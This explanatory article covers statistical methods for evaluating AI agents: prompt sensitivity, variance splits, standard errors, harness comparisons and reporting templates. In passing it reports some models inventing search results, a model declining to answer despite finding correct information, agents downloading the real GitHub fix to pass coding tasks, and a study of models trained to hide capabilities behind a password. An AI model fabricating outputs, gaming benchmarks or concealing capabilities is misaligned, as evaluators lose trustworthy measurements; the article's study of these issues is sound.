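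Format requirements sometimes interact with tool use so strongly that a format problem looks like a bad decision by the model. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that several open models called tools normally when they could answer freely, and produced valid JSON when they had no tools. When tools were available and JSON was required, the models stopped calling tools, and some invented search results instead. The software that enforced the JSON format had blocked the character that begins a tool call in the Qwen models' syntax. Testing tool use and JSON output separately would have missed this fault.

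Changing a prompt's format can also change other things about it, such as its length. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, noted that a detailed JSON prompt is much longer than a simple request to think step by step. On hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the simple request and 52.5% with the JSON prompt. It scored 80.7% with a third prompt, which asked for the same details as the JSON prompt but in ordinary prose. The extra instructions therefore accounted for about 8 points of the loss and the JSON format for about 28. Much of the loss from the JSON format came from replies that ran out of tokens, which a higher limit might have prevented.

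An interaction takes more data to measure than a main effect. With 100 separate episodes in each cell and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for a main effect and 20 for the interaction. The invented 12-point interaction could easily be due to chance, and the evaluator would need about 270 episodes per cell to bring the margin down to 12 points. Using the same tasks in every cell usually reduces the number of episodes needed, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

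## Estimating how much of a score depends on the prompt

Comparing scores with and without a reasoning instruction tests two particular prompts, and another evaluator might have worded either one differently. The six ReAct prompts for ALFWorld differed only in their demonstrations, yet their scores ranged from 48% to 71%. Chance alone would usually produce a range of 11 points or less, and this 23-point range is about as large as the average gain from adding thoughts. An evaluator who ran only one of the six prompts would not have known whether its score was typical.

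Running several prompts solves this problem if the prompts are equivalent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires them to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts are therefore separate conditions, and an evaluator comparing them should write several wordings of each.

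### Splitting the variation between tasks and prompts

Suppose a model attempts four tasks under three equivalent prompts, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Task | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Score | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean here is 0.5 and every result is 0.5 away from it, so the total variance is 0.25. It splits into two parts:

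total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within tasks

The success rates in the last column are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 away from their mean, so the variance between tasks is (1/4 + 1/36 + 1/36 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.139. The variance within a task with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0 for tasks A and D and 2/9 for tasks B and C, or 0.111 on average. The within-task share of the total variance is 0.111 / 0.25, or 44%.

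Only part of the within-task variance comes from some prompts being better overall, so a within-task share of 44% doesn't mean that changing the prompt moves the score by 44 points. The three prompts score 50%, 25% and 75%, and the variance of those scores is 0.042. The remaining 0.069 comes from prompts that help on some tasks but not others. If a benchmark had three tasks with the results 110, 101 and 011, every prompt would score 67% even though all the variance was within tasks. An evaluator should therefore report the score under each prompt as well as the within-task share.

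### What Brittlebench found

In a 2024 study, Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. According to Messing, these changes alone moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. That figure is a worst case from an older generation of models.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-part split to more recent models. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not change the correct answer. A language model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, and found only five that had lost essential information.

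The table shows how far average accuracy fell, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding around the question | Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
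| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting quotation marks around the question caused the largest drop, about 21 points. Paraphrasing, the change most like having a second evaluator write the same prompt, made little difference to any of these models except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions easier by standardising their language.

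A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between nearly tied models. Some changes left the order mostly intact, while quotation marks and extra blank lines disrupted it far more. Variance within tasks made up about half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

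Some of this sensitivity is probably format failure, because the scorer accepted only a letter inside an answer tag. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would have scored above 20%, so many replies probably contained no answer the scorer could read.

These results give evaluators of agents a reason to test several prompts, but they don't show how large the effect will be, because all the benchmarks are single-turn. An agent might recover from a confusing prompt once it sees the environment, or an early misunderstanding might spoil all its later steps. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may not hold at higher reasoning settings. In a separate test, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from word-level changes only slightly, from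 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Another limitation is that Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so chance variation in a model's answers would count as sensitivity to the prompt. They therefore describe the within-task share as an upper bound on the prompt's effect.

### Separating prompt effects from chance

Chance matters more for agents because an episode involves many decisions, any of which could go differently on a rerun. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time whatever the prompt. If an evaluator runs it once under each of three prompts, there is a 75% chance that the results will differ and the task will look sensitive to the prompt when it isn't.

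With repeated runs of the same prompt, the variance splits into three parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + variance between prompts within a task + variance between runs of the same prompt

Romanou and colleagues derive this version too, though they don't have the repeated runs needed to use it. In symbols, if Y is the result, D the task, P the prompt and R the run, it is

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

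where E is an average and the vertical bar means "for a given". The middle term, for example, takes the agent's success rate under each prompt, finds how much those rates vary within a task, and averages over tasks.

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easier than the other half, and an agent has these chances of success:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | 90% | 50% | 70% |
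| Harder tasks | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The variance is 0.04 between tasks, 0.04 between prompts and 0.17 between runs, so the prompt accounts for 16% of the total of 0.25. An evaluator who ran each prompt once and used the two-part split would, on average, find half of the variance within tasks and could attribute all of that half to the prompt.

Running each prompt twice is enough to show how much of the disagreement between prompts is run-to-run variation. In this example, two runs of the same prompt would disagree on 34% of tasks and two runs under different prompts would disagree on 50%, so only the extra 16 percentage points come from the prompt.

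Repeated runs are still necessary when the temperature is set to zero, which tells a model to pick its most probable next word every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this setting wherever a model allowed it. The study ran agents built on 15 models five times per task on GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. All the agents often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another.

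Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, but changing the names and data formats in the tools made little difference to most models. The researchers measured robustness to paraphrasing by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original prompts and capping the result at 1. Because of the cap, random variation between runs can lower the score but can't raise it above 1, so chance may account for some of the apparent sensitivity.

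*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both related prompts and repeated runs to test 18 current models. The test has 136 groups of four related questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to calculate its chance of getting several runs right in a row.

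| Model | One run | Four runs of one question | Four runs of all four related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is almost as likely to get a question right in all four runs as in a single run, so its few failures are mostly on questions it gets wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna varies much more between runs. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

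Questions in the same group can differ in more than wording, since a variant may change the objects in the picture and therefore the right answer. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few failures on the other three questions. That variant was probably harder for models in general. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that earlier models had failed, and they allowed no tools. The table is therefore better evidence that current models can be inconsistent than of how much wording affects them.

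### Deciding whether a gain could be chance

LLM CHESS shows how uncertain a score can be even when the test involves many turns. Kolasani and colleagues played only 30 games per set-up and did not aim to rank models precisely. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get over unlimited games. For n games that each end in a win or a loss, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

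where p is the score. The score for o4-mini in the default set-up was 73.3%, which gives a standard error of about 8 points. This is an upper bound, because draws count as half a win and make the results less spread out.

When the prompt always included the board, o4-mini scored 83.3%, 10 points above the default. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here it is 10.6 points, so the 10-point rise could easily be chance. With `make_move` as the only command, the score rose to 96.7%. That is about 2.7 standard errors of the difference above the default, which would be unlikely if the set-up had no effect.

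o4-mini probably lost no games in the default set-up, because it had no instruction failures and the random opponent almost never checkmated a reasoning model. Its score of 73.3% would then mean 14 wins and 16 draws, which lowers the standard error to 4.6 points. If it also lost no games in the other two set-ups, the first gain is 1.6 standard errors and the second is more than 4. The conclusions stay the same, but the evidence for the second gain is much stronger.

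Testing several prompts and reporting the best score can also overstate a model's performance. Messing calculates the overstatement by multiplying the standard error by the expected maximum of that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. For six equally good prompts, the multiplier is about 1.27, so with a standard error of 8 points, the best prompt would appear about 10 points better than it really was. An evaluator who picks the best of six prompts should therefore test it again on new games before reporting its score.

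More games would also help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many games. If we use the upper bound, each set-up would need about 130 games for a 10-point gain like the one above to exceed the 95% margin of error.

### Comparing prompts on the same tasks

A cheaper way to reduce uncertainty is to run both prompts on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Tasks that both prompts solve, or that neither solves, then don't affect the estimated difference. If prompt B alone solves b tasks out of n and prompt A alone solves c, the difference is (b − c) / n and its standard error is

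√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks with prompt A and 60 with prompt B. If it solves 15 tasks only with B and 5 only with A, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, and the 10-point gain is probably real. If those counts are 30 and 20, the standard error is 7 points, and the same gain could be chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the evaluator publishes only the two scores.

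Pairing works the same way when comparing two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a 164-question programming test on which models score around 50%. Two models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores the pairing, and by about 8 if it uses the pairing. Also averaging many runs of each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

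Averaging helps this much because similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Pairing their scores by question therefore cancels most of the variation from difficulty, which usually leaves run-to-run variation as the larger source of noise. Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. If two models have similar scores and each answered every question once, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. This is the same as for a single score. On a 100-task benchmark with scores near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

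Pairing isn't possible in the chess games against a random opponent because no two games follow the same course. Starting each pair of games from the same position would give some of the benefit of pairing.

### Dividing a fixed budget among tasks, prompts and runs

With enough money for 600 episodes, an evaluator could run 600 tasks once or 100 tasks six times. The best choice depends on where the variance comes from. A simplified version of Messing's formula for the squared standard error of a model's score is

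T / N + P / V + I / (N × V) + E / (N × V × R)

The evaluator uses N tasks, V prompts for each task and R runs of each prompt. T is the variance between tasks, P is the variance between the prompts' overall scores, I is the variance caused by prompts that suit some tasks better than others, and E is the variance between runs.

Using more prompts is the only way to reduce P / V. Suppose T is 0.10, P is 0.0025, I is 0.0275 and E is 0.12. With this value of P, the prompts' true scores typically lie about 5 points from their average. The table compares ways to divide the 600 episodes.

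| Tasks | Prompts for each task | Runs of each prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1, the same throughout | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 6.3 points |
| 600 | 1, chosen from six | 1 | 2.9 points |

With a single prompt, the standard error can't fall below 5 points, however many tasks or runs the evaluator adds. Spreading six prompts across 600 different tasks gives the most precise average, but it doesn't show how scores on the same task change with the prompt. The design with three prompts and two runs is less precise but can separate prompt effects from chance.

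Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on scores. Messing tested four equivalent prompts on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and differences between prompts accounted for 2.7%. The best plan was to use every available question before adding prompts. For large budgets, this gave about half the error of using one prompt throughout. Running every question three times was the worst use of the budget.

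Messing also wrote a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off for length. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. A large prompt share may therefore come from one prompt that causes format failures, and evaluators should check for this before concluding that a model is sensitive to wording.

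Wang recommends repeating runs and Messing found it wasteful, but they were estimating different things. Messing wanted one model's average accuracy, which depends heavily on which questions the test includes. Wang was comparing models on the same questions, where most of that variation cancels out. Even in a paired comparison, adding a new task usually helps more than rerunning an old one, because it reduces the noise from both task selection and run-to-run variation. Repeated runs are most useful when no more tasks are available, which is common with agentic benchmarks because they are often small.

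The evaluator also has to decide whether to estimate accuracy on these particular tasks or on tasks like them. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The choice of tasks adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so the T / N term disappears. Most readers care about generalized accuracy, but published error bars often cover only benchmark accuracy. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, the official intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and harness, and they separate none of them.

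A small pilot can show where the variance comes from. For example, running 30 tasks twice with each of three prompts takes 180 episodes, which is enough to reveal a very unstable agent or a prompt that causes many format failures. However, three prompts give only a rough idea of how much a fourth might differ.

### Noise from the machines

Scores can also change because of the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores under six computing resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest limit, which ended an attempt as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task.

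Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly reduced crashes. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Raising resources further increased success by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-science tools, which uses up all the memory under a tight limit, while others write the calculation themselves and need far less.

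The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, the software bug test, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

A difference in machines can look like a prompt effect if an evaluator runs all the episodes for one prompt before starting the next. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, possibly because of server traffic, though they didn't measure this. Alternating prompts on the same machines, with the same memory and time limits, spreads such changes evenly across the prompts. Repeating part of the test on another day would show how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same.

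## Comparing models fairly and reporting the result

A comparison between two scores can be unfair even when they differ by far more than chance would explain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must learn by playing, scored on how many levels the model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for keeping the model's reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, argues in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the two harnesses measure different things.

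### Three policies for comparing models

| Policy | Question it answers | Who favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common prompt for all models | How do the models compare under identical conditions? | Leaderboards that want a neutral test | The prompt may be familiar to only some of the models |
| The best prompt found for each model, with an equal tuning budget | How well does each model do with the same amount of help? | Researchers comparing skill at a task | "Equal" is hard to define, and tuning can fit the test too closely |
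| Each developer's own harness | How well does each model work as its developer intends? | Developers, and customers choosing a product | The score combines the model with the software around it |

Giving every model the same prompt prevents evaluators from helping one more than another, and lets anyone add a new model later under the same conditions. Such comparisons have been rare for agents. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models on their list in the same harness. But identical prompts don't give every model an equal chance if one of them was trained on that format, and Brittlebench found that small changes in wording can reorder models with similar scores.

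Tuning a prompt for each model reduces this problem, but the evaluator must decide whether to give each model the same budget or the same number of practice episodes, since the same money buys more episodes on a cheaper model. A workable rule is to try the same number of prompts on the same practice tasks for every model, include the common prompt among them, and publish the cost.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the third policy. It recommends evaluating models with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, because those match how people use the models. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, largely accepts this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and the developer didn't design them for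 the benchmark. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, and asks for clear reporting of settings and costs.

A model developer's own harness isn't always the strongest. In *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared its default harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measured each model's time horizon, which is based on how long the tasks the model can complete would take a person. Neither product outperformed METR's harnesses for the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of METR's harnesses is a plain ReAct loop and another consults an adviser model before every action, so the harnesses differed in more than their prompts.

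Evaluators with the budget for it should report results under two policies, as ARC Prize now does, because the second result can change how readers interpret the first. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning. A reader who saw only the standard results might think the games require a lot of reasoning effort, but the model could do nearly as well with little effort once it kept its earlier work.

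### Why evaluators of dangerous capabilities tune harder

A prompt that slightly lowers both scores may do little harm when an evaluator is choosing between two customer-service models. But when an evaluator is testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a poor prompt could make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore put much more effort into elicitation.

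METR (2024) recommends aiming for a score that represents the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement." One reason is that others may later fine-tune, prompt or otherwise modify the model, in which case testing it exactly as released would underestimate the risk.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar approach. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools and multiple attempts, and having groups of models criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its checklist also includes setting a baseline, running a pilot, fixing obvious failures and reporting methods that didn't work.

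Even strong elicitation can miss capabilities, and researchers have sometimes elicited new ones long after a model's release. *The Elicitation Game* studies this problem by training models to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the capability is there, which they wouldn't with an ordinary model, so they can check whether an elicitation method finds it.

Evaluators can also overestimate capability. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that this can happen when they treat real failures as spurious. For example, an evaluator might excuse a model's repeated failure to run its own program, although a person misusing the model would face the same problem.

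Equal tuning budgets matter less when the question is whether one model can cross a danger threshold, because a model that crosses it only after a month of tuning has still crossed it. But if the evaluator then claims that this model is more dangerous than another, the other model needs a month of tuning too.

### What changing the whole harness does

Much of the evidence on agent set-ups comes from comparing whole harnesses. These differ in much more than their prompts, so a gap between their scores does not measure the prompt's effect.

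Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software tasks, in a standardised harness called SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues took these scores from a leaderboard published by the software vendor Morph. They list differences between the harnesses in tools, context and how each runs the task. The top six models were within 4.9 points of each other in SEAL, so a 9.5-point difference between harnesses could easily change their ranking.

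The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by Kapoor and colleagues, shows larger gaps between harnesses on a small version of the SWE-bench bug-fixing test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for software repair, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. The general-purpose harness requires the model to take every action by writing Python, so the action format, tools and prompts all changed. Claude's score halved, but it led GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses.

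Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on 100 SWE-bench tasks with two runs per cell. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 |

The improved harness compressed the history, shortened the tool descriptions, retried failed tools and parsed replies more leniently. The full harness added self-checks and a way to return to earlier states. A different model ranked first under each harness. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and argue that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks.

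That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses they compared. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and a minimal harness that gives the model almost no help. Comparing one strong and one weak model in two good harnesses could have given the opposite result. The gaps between models within a harness are at most five points, so some of the changes in the models' ranking may be due to chance. The evidence that the full harness helped is stronger, since all three models gained at least 8.5 points.

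In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models through three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness manages tools, context and stopping in its own way, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference in token use. Fifty tasks are also too few to rule out real differences of several points in success rate.

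*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same one, to tell such differences from chance. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE-agent, which differ in their standing instructions, their tools and how they handle long histories. On 45 hard software tasks, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

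Variation between reruns makes some other findings harder to interpret. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that two harnesses running a Qwen model solved almost the same number of 413 software issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. If reruns changed 13% of results there too, about 54 issues would have a different result even with the same harness.

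Liu and Han did find effects in particular pairings of model and harness. On 445 mostly easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A likely cause is that OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit, whereas Claude Code did. Of the 34 OpenCode episodes that ended this way, 33 failed. On the hard tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, its scores in those two harnesses were less than two points apart.

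Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similar interactions in the HAL data. On GAIA, the web-research test, moving from the general-purpose harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. On a test of scientific data analysis, the specialised harness consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. Model rankings stayed similar across harnesses on one scientific coding test but changed substantially on most benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The harnesses differed in tools, memory and number of model calls as well as prompts, and the effects of these differences can't be separated in the data.

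*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) came closer to isolating one part, the handling of the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). Both conditions used the same harness code, but the modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled, interrupted repeated failures, and corrected some predictable command problems. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 tasks in the plain version and 72 in the modified one. With 262,144 tokens, the difference nearly disappeared. This suggests that running out of space was the main problem, although Lewis didn't test the three changes separately.

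These results suggest that a poor match between model and harness can greatly reduce accuracy, while the choice between several well-functioning harnesses often matters little. Accuracy falls when the harness discards the model's reasoning, fills its context window or ends an episode after a cut-off reply. Liu and Han cite a more basic example from Claw-SWE-bench, a comparison of coding harnesses, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

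### Why prompts must be tuned on tasks that don't count

An evaluator who tunes a prompt on the scored tasks is likely to overstate the result, because the best prompt may have scored highest by chance or may contain advice that works only on those tasks.

Luck alone can create a large gap between models if an evaluator tries more prompts for one than for the other. Suppose the evaluator reports the best of 20 equally good prompts for model A but tries only one for model B, and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points. On average, model A would score about 9 points higher even if the two models were equally good. Testing the chosen prompt on new tasks removes this advantage.

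*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) measured how well improvements transfer to new tasks. Models wrote their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, starting from a minimal code repository. In each of two rounds, a model played five development games, studied the records of its play, and could then revise any part of its harness. The researchers also ran every version on 20 other games, whose results the models never saw. They repeated the process 27 times, with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

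| Games | Average score before revision | Average gain after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Five development games | 26.1 | 8.42 points |
| Twenty new games | 24.5 | 2.80 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain on new games runs from -1.44 to 7.35 points, so the revisions may not have helped on average. There is stronger evidence that the gain on the development games was inflated. It was 5.62 points larger than the gain on new games, with an interval of 1.78 to 9.77.

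The average also hides large changes in both directions. Of the harnesses, 15 improved and 12 got worse. One rose from 29.2 to 53.6 on the new games, while another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 as its cost per game dropped by three-quarters. The models changed how the harnesses handled memory, presented the games and scheduled actions, so this is evidence about tuning whole harnesses, not just prompts.

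An earlier version of a prompt is sometimes better than the latest. If Lehmann and Vahdati had picked whichever of the three versions did best on the development games, the average gain on new games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but the result is still a good reason to keep the original prompt as a candidate throughout tuning.

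Instructions tuned on one model can also harm another's performance. AssistantBench, a test of web research, includes an instruction not to guess, which is meant to discourage made-up answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

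Hints about how to do a task need the same check. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test of routine office work with both standard and guided database tasks. The guided tasks include hints about the process, but they also have clearer column names, so a difference in scores between the two kinds of task could come from either change. To isolate the effect of the hints, an evaluator would have to give each model the same tasks with and without them.

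Roig's benchmark also generates each question from a template with new random values, which stops a model from memorising answers. But a prompt can still be tuned by adding advice that suits the template, so the practice tasks should, if possible, come from different templates, or from different software projects in a coding test. Lewis chose the settings for the modified harness partly from runs on the same families of benchmarks, so some of the reported gain could come from tuning. The same settings also helped three other models on the same 169 tasks, which makes it less likely that they suited only one model, but they could still have been tuned to those tasks.

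METR's guidelines call for a development suite for tuning and a separate test suite for the score. Once the evaluator has chosen a prompt for each model, the prompts should stay fixed during the test. If the evaluator makes more changes because of a disappointing test result, those test tasks have been used for tuning, and the evaluator needs new ones for the score.

### A reporting template

The template below includes an invented entry for a chess test with two models.

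| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How the evaluator chose each model's set-up | Common prompt, plus the best of six prompts for each model |
| Model | Exact version, provider and test dates | Version names, developers' own services, 3–7 November |
| Prompts | Every message the harness can send, with examples and tool descriptions | Full text in the code repository |
| Parser | The code, and its error rate on a hand-checked sample | Reads the last line only; 2 errors in 200 replies |
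| Retry rule | The messages, the limit, and the reasons for any reruns | Two format reminders per turn; reruns only for server faults |
| Effort setting | The label, token limit and treatment of earlier reasoning | High; 16,000 tokens per reply; all reasoning kept |
| Failure counts | Failed turns and lost episodes, by type, for each model | Model A: 31 unreadable replies, 4 lost games |
| Runs | Tasks, runs of each task, and what the margin of error covers | 100 starting positions, 3 runs, interval over positions |
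| Tuning budget | Prompts tried, practice tasks, money and working time | Six prompts, 40 other positions, $300 and one day for each model |
| Cost | Tokens and money per solved task | $0.40 for model A, $1.10 for model B |

The exact model version matters because some providers replace a model without changing its name, as Kapoor and colleagues found. Services that resell access may also supply a compressed version by default.

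Failure counts let readers calculate bounds on what the success rate would have been with perfect formatting. Repeated runs help prevent a different mistake, which is treating chance variation between runs as a real effect. When Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points in the first run. In the second, one harness was 3.4 points behind another, a statistically significant gap that could have been published as a harness effect if there had been no other run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

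The report should also describe any network access the agents had. In Liu and Han's early trials with web access, agents downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen episodes. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the connection.

Publishing the configuration files covers much of the template with little extra work. NVIDIA's *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations* describes how the company releases the prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules for its Nemotron models. Its list of bad practices includes choosing a prompt that makes a model look good and reporting the best run instead of the average.

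### Reading a published score

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It had scored 13.3% in the official harness. The announcement gives the effort setting (maximum) and explains the main changes. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material, with a limit of 175,000 tokens.

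The announcement omits the exact prompts, the parser, the retry rule, the number of unusable replies, the number of runs, the margin of error and the tuning budget. Both settings were already standard in OpenAI's products, though, so the company is less likely to have chosen them to suit these games.

Even so, the claim that the new set-up helped is convincing. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one of their harnesses ten times on 20 of the public games, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If OpenAI's scores vary by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The 25-point gain is more than four times that.

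The causes are less certain because OpenAI changed both settings, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. Without failure counts, readers also can't check whether the new harness reduced unreadable replies. OpenAI's explanation that the model no longer had to work out each game from scratch is plausible, since the model spent less time thinking before each action and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

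The score is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. The 8-point lead is only about 1.4 times the estimated standard deviation. The two scores probably also come from different games. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, and 30.2% is about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's official benchmark score of 7.8% but only about 2.3 times its 13.3% on the public games.

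GPT-5.6 Sol can score higher than 38.3%. It scored 100% on the public games with the Tycho harness, which people helped to design. But Tycho's developers used the public games to choose between versions of the harness, so that score may partly reflect tuning to those games.

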